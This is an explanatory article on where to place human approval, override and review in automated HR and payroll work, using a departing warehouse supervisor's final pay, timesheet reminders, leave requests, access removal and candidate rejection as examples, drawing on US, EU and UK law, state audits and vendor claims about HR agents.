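None of these standards sets a minimum rate for detecting errors. They describe the conditions for a good check, such as training, time and authority, which an inspector can verify from documents. A company could therefore comply with the rules even if its checkers miss most errors.

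The employer should also record what the manager opened, whom he spoke to and why he agreed, because an entry such as "Approved, 14:02" shows only that someone clicked a button. This is particularly important in California, where the employer may have to prove that it followed the rules.

### Which laws reach pay

Some of these laws mention pay, but mostly where software decides how much someone's work is worth or whether to pay them. Multiplying nine days of unused holiday by a daily rate is different because the contract and the leave record already determine the amount.

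| Law | Applies from | Main checkpoint | Does it reach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | 2018 | Approval, or review on request under an exception | Only if software alone takes a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | February 2026 | Review on request for most decisions | Only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect |
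| Italy's Decree 179 | 23 October 2026 | Approval | Possibly, if the decision changes the terms of employment |
| Platform Work Directive | Once in national law, due by 2 December 2026 | Approval, override and review | Yes, mainly through explanations and review |
| California privacy regulations | 1 January 2027 | Notice and opt-out, unless a person is genuinely involved | Yes, including salary, hourly pay, bonuses and benefits |
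| Colorado SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Review on request | Only if technology materially influences a decision that the law covers |
| California SB 947 | 1 July 2027 | Approval | Only if the decision is disciplinary |
| EU AI Act | 2 December 2027 for employment systems | Override | Possibly, if high-risk AI helps to decide the terms of work |

The Platform Work Directive covers automated decisions about earnings, including the price of each job. If an app refuses to pay the courier for a delivery, she is entitled to written reasons and can ask for a review. But Article 10(5), which requires a human to make certain decisions, doesn't list refusal of payment. A platform might still need a person's approval to withhold a month's earnings, because that could be as harmful as a suspension, but it probably wouldn't need approval to withhold €4 for one disputed delivery. Courts may have to decide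 how much a platform can withhold without a human decision.

The warehouse isn't a platform, so the directive doesn't apply to the supervisor's final pay. California's privacy regulations could apply if software decided the size of her bonus, for instance by scoring her performance. They are much less likely to apply if payroll software only multiplies her hours by a rate that a person set. The regulations exclude calculators and spreadsheets that don't replace human decision-making, and SB 947 similarly excludes calculators and databases.

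The GDPR is more open to interpretation. Article 22 probably doesn't cover a routine final-pay calculation. But if software flags the supervisor's timesheets as possibly falsified and withholds her entire final payment, that is a judgement about her conduct, and it could leave her unable to pay her rent. The employer should have a person decide before it withholds the money.

The same distinction applies to reminders. An email asking for a laptop has no legal or similarly significant effect, so none of these laws requires anyone to approve it. But if the software counts three unanswered emails and recommends disciplining a current employee, then from July 2027 an employer in California that relies primarily on that recommendation must have a person corroborate it before acting on it.

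For most ordinary final payments, these laws let the employer choose the checkpoint. Wage-payment law separately requires the employer to pay the right amount on time, whether or not anyone approved the calculation.

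## Final pay from calculation to payment

Wage-payment law usually sets a deadline for final pay. If the warehouse is in California and dismisses the supervisor, it must pay all her wages immediately, including unused vacation. If she resigns with at least 72 hours' notice, her wages are due on her last day. If she gives less notice, the employer has 72 hours from when she quits. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Paydays, pay periods, and the final wages* sets out these deadlines, with exceptions for some industries. The usual 72 hours include weekends, so if she quits without notice at 5 p.m. on Friday, her pay is due by 5 p.m. on Monday.

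A manager can bring the deadline for final pay forward without realising it. If an employee gives two weeks' notice and the manager tells her to leave that afternoon, her resignation becomes a dismissal and the employer owes her the final pay straight away.

New York allows more time. The New York State Senate's *Frequency of payments* (2014) requires employers to pay final wages by the regular pay day for the period in which the job ended. If the supervisor leaves on the 6th, during a pay period that ends on the 15th and has its pay day on the 20th, her employer has two weeks to pay her. In the UK, people usually get their final pay on their normal pay date, according to Acas' *Why final pay is different*.

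### What late payment costs

California's penalty for wilfully paying late is one day's wages for each day of delay, up to 30 days. Suppose the supervisor earns $25 an hour and works eight hours a day, so her daily wage is $200. If her final pay is 12 days late, the penalty is 12 × $200 = $2,400. The maximum is 30 × $200 = $6,000, which is more than she earns in a month because the 30 days include weekends and holidays.

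The penalty doesn't depend on how much is missing. If she gets most of her money on time but $400 of vacation pay arrives 12 days late, the employer can still owe the full $2,400 on top of the $400.

"Wilful" is also broader than it sounds. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Waiting time penalty*, an employer acts wilfully if it knows what it is doing and fails to do something within its control. It can't excuse a delay by saying that it pays only on regular pay days, that its payroll office is in another state, or that the employee owes it money. The law firm Seyfarth's guide, *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), adds that mistakes in calculation are generally no defence. Courts can't reduce the penalty, although the guide notes that no California appeal court seems to have decided whether 30 days' wages would be unconstitutionally harsh for a small underpayment.

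A good-faith dispute prevents the penalty, even if the employer eventually loses. The employer needs a reasonable argument, based on law or evidence, that it doesn't owe the wages. If the only problem is that a manager hasn't finished checking, the employer probably doesn't have such an argument.

### Working out the amount

Suppose the supervisor gives two weeks' notice and her last day is a Friday. The software starts with her leaving date, her reason for leaving and her pay rate. It can copy these from the HR system and flag any that don't match other records. If one record says she resigned and another says her manager dismissed her, a person has to find out what happened, because the deadline for her final pay depends on which is true.

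The software can multiply a departing employee's hours by her rate and add overtime. A person has to deal with a missing timesheet or a dispute about when she finished work. On ordinary paydays, California employers can't hold back wages until a timesheet arrives, but they can pay for the scheduled hours they reasonably know she worked. The same approach makes sense for final pay.

**Unused leave.** The software can multiply her unused vacation days by her final daily rate. It should leave out unused sick leave, which California doesn't require employers to pay when someone leaves, according to the California Division of Labor Standards Enforcement's *Final Pay*. Someone needs to check her vacation balance, since the software may have missed days she carried over. Seyfarth says it is an open question whether vacation pay should use the broader "regular rate", which can include some bonuses.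 The employer should get legal advice on this once and then give the software a fixed rule.

**Bonus or commission.** If a contract pays 2% of completed sales, software can calculate the commission. In California, a commission already earned is due with the rest of the final pay, even if the company normally calculates commissions at the end of the month. If the commission still depends on something else, such as the customer paying, it is due as soon as that happens, so the software has to keep checking for the customer's payment after the salesperson has left. It can be harder to determine whether someone has earned a bonus. The supervisor thinks she is owed $300 for meeting a safety target, but the bonus plan doesn't mention people who leave before the end of the quarter.

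New York reduces this problem for commission salespeople by requiring written terms that cover what happens when the job ends. If the employer can't produce them when the state asks, the state presumes the salesperson's version is right.

**Deductions.** The software can apply a list of permitted deductions, but the list has to match local law. The supervisor still owes $500 on her travel loan, and the payroll software normally subtracts whatever a departing employee owes. The California Division of Labor Standards Enforcement's *Payroll Deductions and Offsets Against Wages* cites a 1981 case, Barnhill v. Saunders, as making it unlawful to deduct the whole balance of a debt from final pay, even with the employee's written permission. California also restricts deductions for lost equipment, so the software shouldn't subtract the price of her laptop if she hasn't returned it.

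Software can apply the tax tables once someone has established the facts. In the UK, for example, National Insurance on unused holiday pay depends on whether the contract has ended or continues through a final holiday, according to HMRC's *Earnings Periods*. A wrong end date can therefore lead to the wrong tax, even if the software calculates correctly.

Here is how the supervisor's pay might change when someone checks it:

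| | Software's draft | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| Six days' wages | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Four hours' overtime | $150 | $150 |
| Unused vacation | $1,400 (seven days) | $1,800 (nine days) |
| Travel loan | –$500 | No deduction |
| Total before tax | **$2,250** | **$3,150** |

The disputed $300 bonus is not in either total.

None of these calculations needs an AI agent. SAP's *Payroll compliance and AI trust* argues that AI should flag unusual results rather than replace the software that calculates pay. SAP sells payroll software, but the advice is sensible because fixed rules are easier to test than an AI model. An AI tool might help by flagging that an old email mentions nine days of vacation while the draft lists seven.

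### Why someone should approve the payment

Final pay often looks different from someone's usual pay, so errors are harder to spot by comparing it with last month's. State audits in California suggest that it also goes wrong more often. They compared ordinary pay with the lump sums that departing employees received, mostly for unused leave:

| Employer | Regular payments found wrong | Lump sums found wrong | Lump sums paid late |
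|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Conservation | 0 of 77 | 5 of 51 | 6 of 51 |
| Department of General Services | 4 of 77 | 25 of 56 | 17 of 56 |
| California State Prison, Sacramento | 1 of 77 | 26 of 62 | 12 of 62 |

The samples in three California State Controller's Office audits aren't equally representative. The *Department of Conservation Final Audit Report* (2026) used a random sample of lump sums, but the *Department of General Services Final Audit Report* (2026) covered the 56 largest. In the *California State Prison, Sacramento Final Audit Report* (2026), the auditors also used their own judgement to choose which lump sums to check. Some timesheets for regular pay at the prison were missing, so the auditors may have missed errors in that pay.

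Still, the average underpayment was large, ranging from about $1,900 at the Department of Conservation to $3,600 at General Services, where the auditors blamed staff who had miscalculated leave. At all three employers, payroll staff both entered and reconciled payments, and the auditors found no sign that supervisors regularly checked this work. The audits therefore show how often these payments went wrong without a reliable second check, but not how many errors an approver would have caught.

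Checking after payment would often be too late. By the time a reviewer finds that the supervisor's vacation pay is short, California's deadline has already passed and the penalty may be growing by $200 a day. If the employer has paid her too much, it may struggle to recover the money because it has no future wages to adjust. For similar reasons, approval was the cheapest for final pay in the earlier cost comparison.

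### What the approver should compare

The payroll manager is a good person to approve the payment, as long as he didn't prepare it. He needs to know the local wage rules and have the authority to release part of the payment while someone checks the rest. The supervisor's line manager can confirm her hours, and HR can confirm her leaving date, but neither needs to approve the whole sum.

The manager should compare the draft with records from outside the payroll calculation:

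| Check | Compare with | If they don't match |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | The account used for her last regular pay | Stop the transfer and confirm the account with her, or pay by check |
| Previous payments | The payment log | Stop the payment if she has already received it |
| Leaving date and reason | Her resignation or dismissal letter | Stop the payment if she may not be leaving; otherwise correct the date and deadline |
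| Hours and pay rate | Timesheets and her latest pay agreement | Pay the amount nobody disputes and check the rest |
| Vacation days | Her leave record, including carried-over days | Pay the days nobody disputes and check the rest |
| Deductions | The deductions allowed in that state | Remove any that aren't allowed |
| Total | Her usual pay plus the expected extras | Find out which item explains the difference |

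Only the first three should stop the whole payment. A problem with the account doesn't extend the deadline, so the employer should have a check ready for her last day.

Paying by check also avoids a disagreement about direct deposit. The state's website says that an employee's permission for direct deposit ends when she leaves. But CalChamber's *Final Pay*, from a California business group, says that a 2006 change to the law lets employers use direct deposit for final wages without asking again, and that the state hasn't updated its website. A direct deposit still has to arrive on time.

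### Careful approval and prompt payment

More time to check helps the manager find mistakes, but it can hurt the supervisor. In a 2025 PayrollOrg survey that SAP cites, 77% of workers said they would struggle to meet their financial obligations if their pay were a week late.

Suppose it is Friday afternoon and the manager can't tell whether the employee has seven or nine days of vacation left. Everyone agrees that she is owed at least $2,750, which is the draft amount without the loan deduction. The manager should pay that now, because holding the whole payment until Monday could cost the employer $600 in penalties for the three days.

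He then has to decide whether to pay the other $400 now or check first. If checking takes four days and she turns out to be owed the money, the penalty could be $800. If he pays now and she wasn't owed it, the employer loses at most $400. Paying now is therefore cheaper on average if the chance that she is owed the money is more than one in three. This assumes that the employer would have no good-faith defence and would never recover an overpayment.

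The employer can avoid most of this by starting early. The software should draft her final pay on the day she gives notice, so the payroll specialist has two weeks to check her vacation balance, loan and bonus. On Wednesday the manager can approve a sum based on her scheduled hours through Friday. If her hours change, he approves a new figure. The employer could also decide in advance that if nobody is available to approve a late change, the software will pay the amount already approved and payroll will correct any difference as soon as possible.

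Preparing pay early is risky because something can change after the calculation. California's state government recovered more than $8.5 million in mistaken pay from its employees in 2025, according to Industry Insider. A spokesperson for the controller's office said errors happen when someone's salary or benefits change after the payroll cutoff, because the state prepares pay before the month ends. The supervisor's employer should therefore check her hours again on Friday.

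For a dismissal, payroll needs to prepare the final payment before the manager tells the employee. Few people should be able to see the draft, because otherwise the employee might learn about the dismissal from a colleague. The employer also needs a deputy approver who can act within hours, including at weekends in case an employee quits without notice. Without one, the employer would miss the payment deadline if the payroll manager were ill on an employee's last day.

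#### Disputed items

The supervisor and the warehouse still disagree about the $300 safety bonus. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 206* requires a California employer in a wage dispute to pay the wages it agrees it owes, on time and without conditions. The warehouse has to pay the $3,150 on her last day, and can't make her sign away her claim to the bonus first. If it withholds the undisputed money, it loses its good-faith defence, even if it turns out to be right about the bonus.

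The software should therefore let the manager release some items and hold others. Someone should then tell the employee what the employer is still checking, why, and when she will get an answer. If the Labor Commissioner later decides that she is owed the bonus, the employer must pay within ten days of receiving notice. An employer that can afford to pay but wilfully doesn't may also owe her triple any foreseeable damages from the delay.

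### Underpayments

An employer that finds an underpayment should correct it immediately. If it waits two weeks for the next regular pay day, the penalty could reach $2,800 for $400 of missing vacation pay. The penalty may keep growing even after the employer mails a check. In one of the Department of Industrial Relations' examples, an employee who quit with proper notice received his check three days after his employer mailed it, and the penalty grew until the check arrived.

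The employer also shouldn't wait for the state to settle the matter. The penalty keeps growing after an employee files a wage claim with the Labor Commissioner, though it stops if she goes to court. The employer should pay the supervisor what it owes her even if she never complains. A deputy can approve the correction the same day because there is only one figure to check.

### Overpayments

Employers can recover an overpayment much more easily from current employees than from former ones, who have no later pay to deduct it from. Under Cardiff and Vale University Health Board's *All Wales Recovery of Overpayments Procedure*, payroll can recover some overpayments automatically from later pay over up to three months. The deduction can't exceed 30% of gross monthly pay, and staff receive a letter beforehand.

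California makes overpayments harder still to recover. *Deductions for Overpayment of Wages* (California Division of Labor Standards Enforcement, 1999) allows deductions from ordinary pay only if the employee has voluntarily agreed in writing. The deduction can't exceed the agreed amount or leave the employee with less than the minimum wage. Without an agreement, the employer has to ask for the money or sue.

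The California Division of Labor Standards Enforcement's *Wage Deduction Authorization For Overpayments Due to Payroll Practice* (2008) goes further for final pay and rules out any deduction for earlier overpayments. An employer that makes one could face the late-payment penalty because it hasn't paid all the final wages. Seyfarth says the agency's position may be inconsistent with the Barnhill ruling, so a court might disagree with the agency, but an employer would be taking a risk by relying on that.

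The supervisor's notice period is a good time to look for overpayments. If payroll finds one before her last ordinary payday, she can agree to repay it from that payment. She might also agree to repay part of her travel loan this way. After she leaves, the employer should send a clear request for any remaining debt and offer instalments. A person should decide whether to sue, since a lawsuit over $150 would probably cost more than it recovered.

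UK employers have more freedom to make deductions. According to Acas' *Holidays and final pay*, they can deduct pay from an employee's final wages for any holiday taken beyond what the employee had built up, if the contract allows it or the employee agreed in writing beforehand.

Recovering overpayments from former employees can be slow. Highland Council in Scotland had £614,092 to recover from former staff after an audit of 2022–23, and by November 2024 it had recovered only 25%, according to HR Grapevine's *Council scrambles to reclaim £600k overpaid to ex-workers* (2024). The council offers current staff a repayment plan, but former staff who don't pay may end up in court, Personnel Today reports.

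An approver might not have prevented many of Highland Council's salary overpayments. The council's *Salary Overpayments Update* attributes 60% of its inaccurate payments to late notifications. If nobody tells payroll that someone has left, the software pays a normal salary and the approver sees nothing unusual. The council also reports 99.89% payment accuracy, but this appears to compare £545,770 in overpayments with total staff costs of about £498 million, and it doesn't show how often the council pays departing staff correctly.

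### After approval

Until the payments go out, the specialist should be able to remove the supervisor's payment from the bank file without delaying anyone else's, for example if the supervisor's timesheet changes. The employer then has to send the corrected payment before the deadline.

The supervisor can also check the payment herself. Acas advises employers to make clear on the payslip what each payment and deduction is for. "Vacation: 7 days at $200" would let her see that two days are missing, while "Other pay: $1,400" might not. The payslip should also give a phone number for questions.

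Someone should review each final payment on the next working day, at least in California, where a monthly sample might not find an error until the penalty has reached its maximum. The reviewer should confirm that the money arrived, check that it matches the approved amount, and note anything still owed, such as the disputed bonus.

The reviewer also needs to make sure that the employer doesn't pay the supervisor twice for the same leave. At the Department of General Services, staff hadn't properly reduced the leave balances of 54 of the 56 departing employees whose records the auditors checked, so the department risked paying for that leave again. The same was true of 46 of the 62 employees at the prison. Software can set the supervisor's balance to zero once her payment has cleared, but it should keep the old figure in case she disputes it.

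Her regular salary has to stop as well. An audit in New South Wales found that one government agency had paid 481 former employees in the previous financial year, including some who had resigned as far back as 2018, according to the Australian Payroll Association's *NSW Audit Reveals Hundreds of Public Servants Continued to Be Paid*. One person received more than A$295,000. Before each payroll run, the software should check the payments against the list of people who have left and hold any match until someone confirms that the employer still owes the money.

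## Routine reminders and other HR tasks

A wrong reminder usually costs its reader a few seconds. Suppose a company has 2,000 hourly workers who must submit their timesheets by noon each Monday, and about 80 of them forget. The software handles this in five steps:

1. At 1 p.m. it lists every current hourly worker with no timesheet for the week that ended on Sunday.
2. It removes anyone who was on leave all week.
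3. It puts each person's name, the dates and a link into a fixed message, and sends it.
4. It logs the message and the record that triggered it.
5. It checks again before sending a second reminder on Tuesday. On Wednesday it gives the remaining names to the payroll specialist, who phones them.

A reminder to finish a training course works the same way, starting from a list of incomplete courses. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, describes similar reminders for performance reviews.

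If an HR coordinator had to approve each message, she would see a name, a date and familiar wording. To find a mistake, she would have to open the timesheet system, where the software got its information. The recipient can spot a mistake much more easily. If the packer submitted her timesheet on Saturday and still gets a reminder, she knows at once that it's wrong. She can ignore it or reply, and a second message usually corrects the mistake. This is why approving each reminder cost far more than it saved in the earlier comparison.

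Recipients notice errors only in the messages they get. If the reminder software leaves out everyone who joined in the past month, new starters may miss a safety course and nobody will complain.

As with the laptop reminder, the coordinator should instead approve the template and the recipient rule once. The rule needs as much attention as the wording, and she can test it with a dry run, in which the software produces Monday's list without sending anything. If she recognises two people on parental leave among the 83 names, the rule needs fixing.

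Each month she can then check ten people who got a reminder and ten who didn't. She should draw the second ten from people whose timesheets were late, since most other workers never needed a reminder.

Anyone in HR or payroll should be able to stop the run. Stopping it by mistake only delays 80 people's reminders by an hour.

### When a reminder needs more than a template

A routine reminder can reveal health information. Suppose a company runs a course for staff returning after surgery, and its software emails everyone who hasn't finished it, with all the addresses visible. Even if the wording is bland, each recipient can see who else has had an operation. An approver who read only the template would miss this.

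Nobody can take back a disclosure like that. An email system may be able to delete unread copies, but a colleague may already have read the email, forwarded it or seen it on her phone's lock screen. Asking recipients to ignore the email may prompt more of them to open it. The employer can tell the people affected and ask recipients to delete the email, which limits the spread but doesn't restore the privacy of those affected.

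The best protection is to keep the information out of the message. The software can send each reminder to one person, with only the text "You have a task to complete", and put the details behind a login. It should block any reminder that uses data from a medical field. If a message has to mention someone's health, a person who already has permission to see that information should approve it individually, because showing it to anyone else for approval would itself be a disclosure.

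In October 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services sent layoff notices to about 1,760 employees. It told a court that it had sent nearly 780 of the notices (44%) in error because of "data discrepancies and processing errors", according to Government Executive's *CDC employees sort through chaotic 'outbreak of firings' followed by some reversals* (2025). The union said officials withdrew about 700 notices at the department's Centers for Disease Control and Prevention a day after sending them. Government Executive doesn't say how much of the process was automated, but software working from a faulty list could send notices to too many people in seconds.

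A timesheet reminder that reached all 2,000 workers would be less upsetting, though it could still overwhelm payroll with replies. The software should hold the run for approval if the list is much longer than usual, say above 150 names. It can also send the first 20 messages and wait an hour, so that anyone who got one by mistake has time to object. For layoff notices, someone should check each name before any are sent, because even a first batch of 20 could wrongly tell people they have lost their jobs.

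**Threats of discipline.** A reminder that a timesheet is late and a warning that the lateness may lead to discipline can come from the same trigger, but the warning needs a different checkpoint. Amazon, for example, gives warehouse workers a balance of unpaid time off and deducts from it when they are absent. If the balance falls below zero, they automatically receive emails warning of discipline, up to dismissal, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's account of a lawsuit against the company, *Lyster v. Amazon.com Services, LLC*.

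Cayla Lyster, who has a connective-tissue disorder, worked at an Amazon warehouse in New York State and asked for a chair, among other things. She alleges that Amazon put her on unpaid leave while it considered her requests, kept deducting time from her balance, and then threatened to fire her for the absences. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the proposed class action, filed in November 2025, alleges that such practices make workers afraid to ask for help with a disability. According to her lawyers' organisation, Better Balance, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission found that her claims had merit (*Amazon Workers File Class Action Holding the Behemoth Accountable*).

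Amazon denies breaking the law and says its staff review each accommodation request individually, according to CBS News' *Amazon sued in class action lawsuit over workplace absence practices*. Fortune (2026) reports that four former warehouse employees filed a separate proposed nationwide suit in September 2026, accusing Amazon of penalising some pregnant workers for taking time off for hospital visits.

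Whatever the courts decide, a person who reviews a request for a chair isn't also checking the warning email. If Lyster's account is right, the software could have reported her balance accurately each time and still sent a warning in error, because it should not have deducted the time. An apology may not help much if she has already decided that asking for a chair could get her fired. A person should therefore approve each warning after finding out why the employee was absent. The software should also stop deducting time while a request is pending, so that fewer wrong warnings reach the approver.

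For notices with a legal deadline, the main danger is that they won't be sent. If each of Colorado's 30-day notices about automated decisions needs approval and the approver is on holiday, the employer may miss the deadline, and sending a message later won't fix that.

Someone with legal knowledge should approve the template in advance, and the software should send each notice by default, perhaps on day 10. A named person should then check that it arrived, since an email to a closed account may not count. If it didn't arrive, there are still 20 days to post a letter. Staff should be able to pause a notice that contains an error, but the pause should end with an alert well before day 30. If the decision itself needs a person's approval, they have to give it before the notice is sent.

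### Ten common tasks

The same reasoning gives a starting point for other HR work. The table assumes an ordinary case, and local law may require more.

| Task | Likely harm from an error | Reversibility | Main checkpoint | Supporting checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview scheduling | A missed or clashing interview | High until the job is filled | Override, including by the candidate | Review of missed interviews |
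| Candidate rejection | A lost chance of a job, perhaps through bias | Low once someone else is hired | Approval | Review of a random sample and of selection rates |
| Offer letters | The wrong salary or terms | Low once the candidate accepts or resigns elsewhere | Approval | Review of the first payslip against the offer |
| Leave requests | A missed family event, or a short-staffed shift | Low for a refusal once the date passes | Override for grants, approval for refusals | Review of refusals and slow answers |
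| Timesheet corrections | Too much or too little pay | High if payroll finds the error soon | Review | Approval of unusually large batches |
| Benefits enrolment | No cover, or the wrong plan | Low after enrolment closes | Approval by the employee | Review before enrolment closes |
| Bank-detail changes | Wages sent to a fraudster | Low within hours of payment | Approval | Override until the payment goes out |
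| Access removal | A former employee copies data, or a current one can't work | High for a lockout, low for copied data | Review soon afterwards | Override, to restore access |
| Answers to policy questions | Someone acts on wrong advice | High until they act | Review of a sample | Approval of answers on sensitive matters |
| Dismissal | Loss of income and reputation | Low | Approval | Review on appeal |

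In several rows, the harm depends on timing. An employee who picks the wrong health plan can easily change it while enrolment is open, but may have to wait a year once it closes. Reviewing a sample the following month would be too late to help her, so HR should look for unusual choices, such as a parent dropping a child's cover, during enrolment.

Reasonable employers could disagree about leave, access removal and candidate rejection. Software companies' product descriptions give some idea of what employers can now buy for these tasks, but they are sales claims, not independent tests.

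### Leave requests

If the software wrongly gives the packer next Tuesday off, the shift manager has a week to find cover. If it wrongly refuses, the packer may miss her father's operation, and reversing the decision afterwards would not help. The software can check her leave balance and count how many others are away, but it may have no record of why she is asking, and the law protects some absences even when they leave the shift short.

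The software can grant any time-off request that fits the employee's balance and leaves enough staff, and send the rest to the manager. It can still warn an employee that she has asked for three days and has only two, as long as she can submit the request anyway.

Automatic approval of leave has a fairness problem. If only eight people can be off on Christmas Eve, the places go to whoever clicks first, which favours people who aren't on the warehouse floor when requests open. A manager should allocate popular dates instead. Automatic approval is also harder to reverse once a packer has booked flights, so a manager who wants to override it should do so within a day or two.

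Requiring a person to make any refusal doesn't help if that person never answers. If an employee asks for 14 May off and is still waiting on 15 May, the effect is the same as a refusal. The request needs a time limit and a deputy, and if neither manager answers, granting the day off is usually the less harmful default.

Workday (2026) says its agent handles leave requests using each employer's existing approvals and rules, so the employer decides whether a person must approve them. Harmony (2026), which sells AI agents that answer employees' questions in chat, says any action on an employee's record requires human approval. If that includes a single day off, Harmony's rule is stricter than the table, and the packer would have to wait for an answer the software could give at once.

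### Access removal

When someone leaves, their access to company systems should end at the agreed time, even if that is 5 p.m. on a Friday. If the removal had to wait until Monday for approval, an angry former employee would have a weekend to download customer records. Removing access by mistake is annoying, but the IT team can usually restore an account in minutes.

Acting before review makes sense only if the software suspends the account rather than deleting it. Deletion may permanently destroy a mailbox, so it should wait, perhaps for 30 days, and require approval. The reviewer should check removals the same day, because a monthly check wouldn't help an employee who can't log in to do her job. The reviewer should also look for accounts that the software missed, such as a shared login for a delivery company's website, because former employees won't report that they still have access.

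If someone enters the wrong end date for 200 temporary workers, the software could lock them all out, so a large batch of account closures should wait for approval unless there is a security emergency. An employee whose login stops working an hour before a meeting with HR will guess that she is about to lose her job. A person has to approve the dismissal anyway, and should also set when her access ends.

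Software companies already offer automatic removal of access. Employment Hero has templates that deactivate an employee's Microsoft or Google account when the employment ends. Workday (2026) announced in May that its IT product would trigger access changes automatically when people join, change roles or leave. *Zendesk launches AI agents for employee service tasks* (Salivio, 2026) reports that Zendesk's new agents choose the next step in a request, then carry it out through workflows that the customer's administrators have built, including those for departures and access approvals. Zendesk says 300 early customers ran 6 million workflows in five weeks, or about 4,000 per customer per week. Few employers could approve each one at that volume, but the figure does not show how many went wrong.

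### Candidate rejection

Mistakes are harder to notice in automated rejections of job applicants than in automated reminders. An employee who gets a timesheet reminder knows whether she submitted her timesheet, but a rejected applicant doesn't know whether the software misread her résumé or found someone better. The employer doesn't find out either, because it never sees how she would have done the job. Rejections are still appealing to automate because there are so many of them, with a company that has 200 applicants for one job rejecting 199.

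Having a recruiter approve every rejection, at three minutes each, would take about ten hours for this vacancy. It might achieve little, since people in the University of Washington experiment mostly followed biased recommendations. An employer could reasonably conclude that the money for the recruiter's time would be better spent on testing the software.

Approval is still the better main checkpoint because hardly anyone else could notice a mistake. The employer can reduce the work, though. Software could reject applicants who lack something the job legally requires, such as a forklift licence, as long as they receive the reason and can correct a mistake. A recruiter would read the remaining applications before seeing the software's ranking. Someone else would then review a random sample of all the rejections and compare selection rates between groups. If the employer sends rejections only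 after that review, it can still invite someone it wrongly turned down.

Workday similarly advises that AI may screen candidates but not reject them "single-handedly". Workday (2026) says its recruiting agent also needs a recruiter's approval before it contacts potential candidates. ADP (2026), another large payroll company, says partners' agents in its online store can find candidates while "keeping hiring decisions in the recruiter's hands".

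A promise that a person will make the hiring decision may not cover rejections. Workday says its agent "grades" candidates and leaves the hiring decision to recruiters. Suppose such an agent puts 20 of 200 applicants at the top of its list and the recruiter chooses one of them. If she never opened the other 180 applications, the software in effect rejected them. An employer should check how far down the list its recruiters read.

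### What companies say about other tasks

Most of the companies describe some human involvement in payroll, but often not in enough detail to identify the checkpoint. ADP (2026) says its agents look for discrepancies in pay and help to fix them "under human oversight", which could mean that a person approves each correction or that someone can look at the corrections later. BambooHR (2026) says its software carries payroll reminders, such as a note about a bonus, into the payroll itself, "with the ability to review and edit before applying". This is approval only if the bonus waits until someone accepts it, and in either case the reminder is no longer routine, because it adds money to someone's pay.

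DianaHR (2026) describes an agent that reads an emailed request to add a new employee, checks that the offer letter is complete and signed, and enters the details into the payroll system with "minimal human intervention". Someone has approved the terms by signing the letter, but the signatures don't show that the agent copied the salary correctly or that the email came from the employer. A forged letter could put a nonexistent worker on the payroll. DianaHR gives each client a human specialist, who could check new entries before the first payday.

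Direct-deposit changes are also a target for automation. In TechTarget's *This could be the year AI automation takes over HR* (2026), the analyst Holger Mueller lists them among the common tasks worth automating because they happen so often. Software can do most of that work, as long as a person confirms who sent the new account number before it takes effect. An analyst at Gartner, a research company, told TechTarget that midsize and large employers were only in the early stages of using AI agents in HR.

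SAPinsider reports that an SAP agent looks for answers to policy questions and raises a ticket if it can't find one. Harmony's agents cite a source and pass the question to HR when there isn't one. This should reduce invented answers, but an agent can still cite last year's parental-leave policy. An employee who relies on it may plan her leave around pay she won't get, so whoever reviews the monthly sample should compare the answers with the current policy.

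It is harder to assess SAP's broader claim that its assistants can run core HR processes from start to finish while people stay "firmly in control of outcomes" (SAP, 2026). ERP Today's *SAP Autonomous HCM Explained* points out that what matters to a customer is where human approval sits in the process. Workday says customers decide which actions its agents take alone, which need review and which a person decides, and that it logs every action and who approved it. These settings would let an employer follow the table or automate much more. In October 2026, only early adopters could use the background version of Workday's recruiting agent, and Workday planned to offer early adopters a background version of its payroll agent in early 2027.

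ERP Today's *Workday Is Testing How Much Enterprise AI Should Be Allowed to Do* advises HR and finance leaders to hold off on wide use until they understand how approvals and exceptions work in practice. They could test this by submitting a pay correction in a test account, leaving the approval request unanswered, and checking whether the correction goes through anyway.
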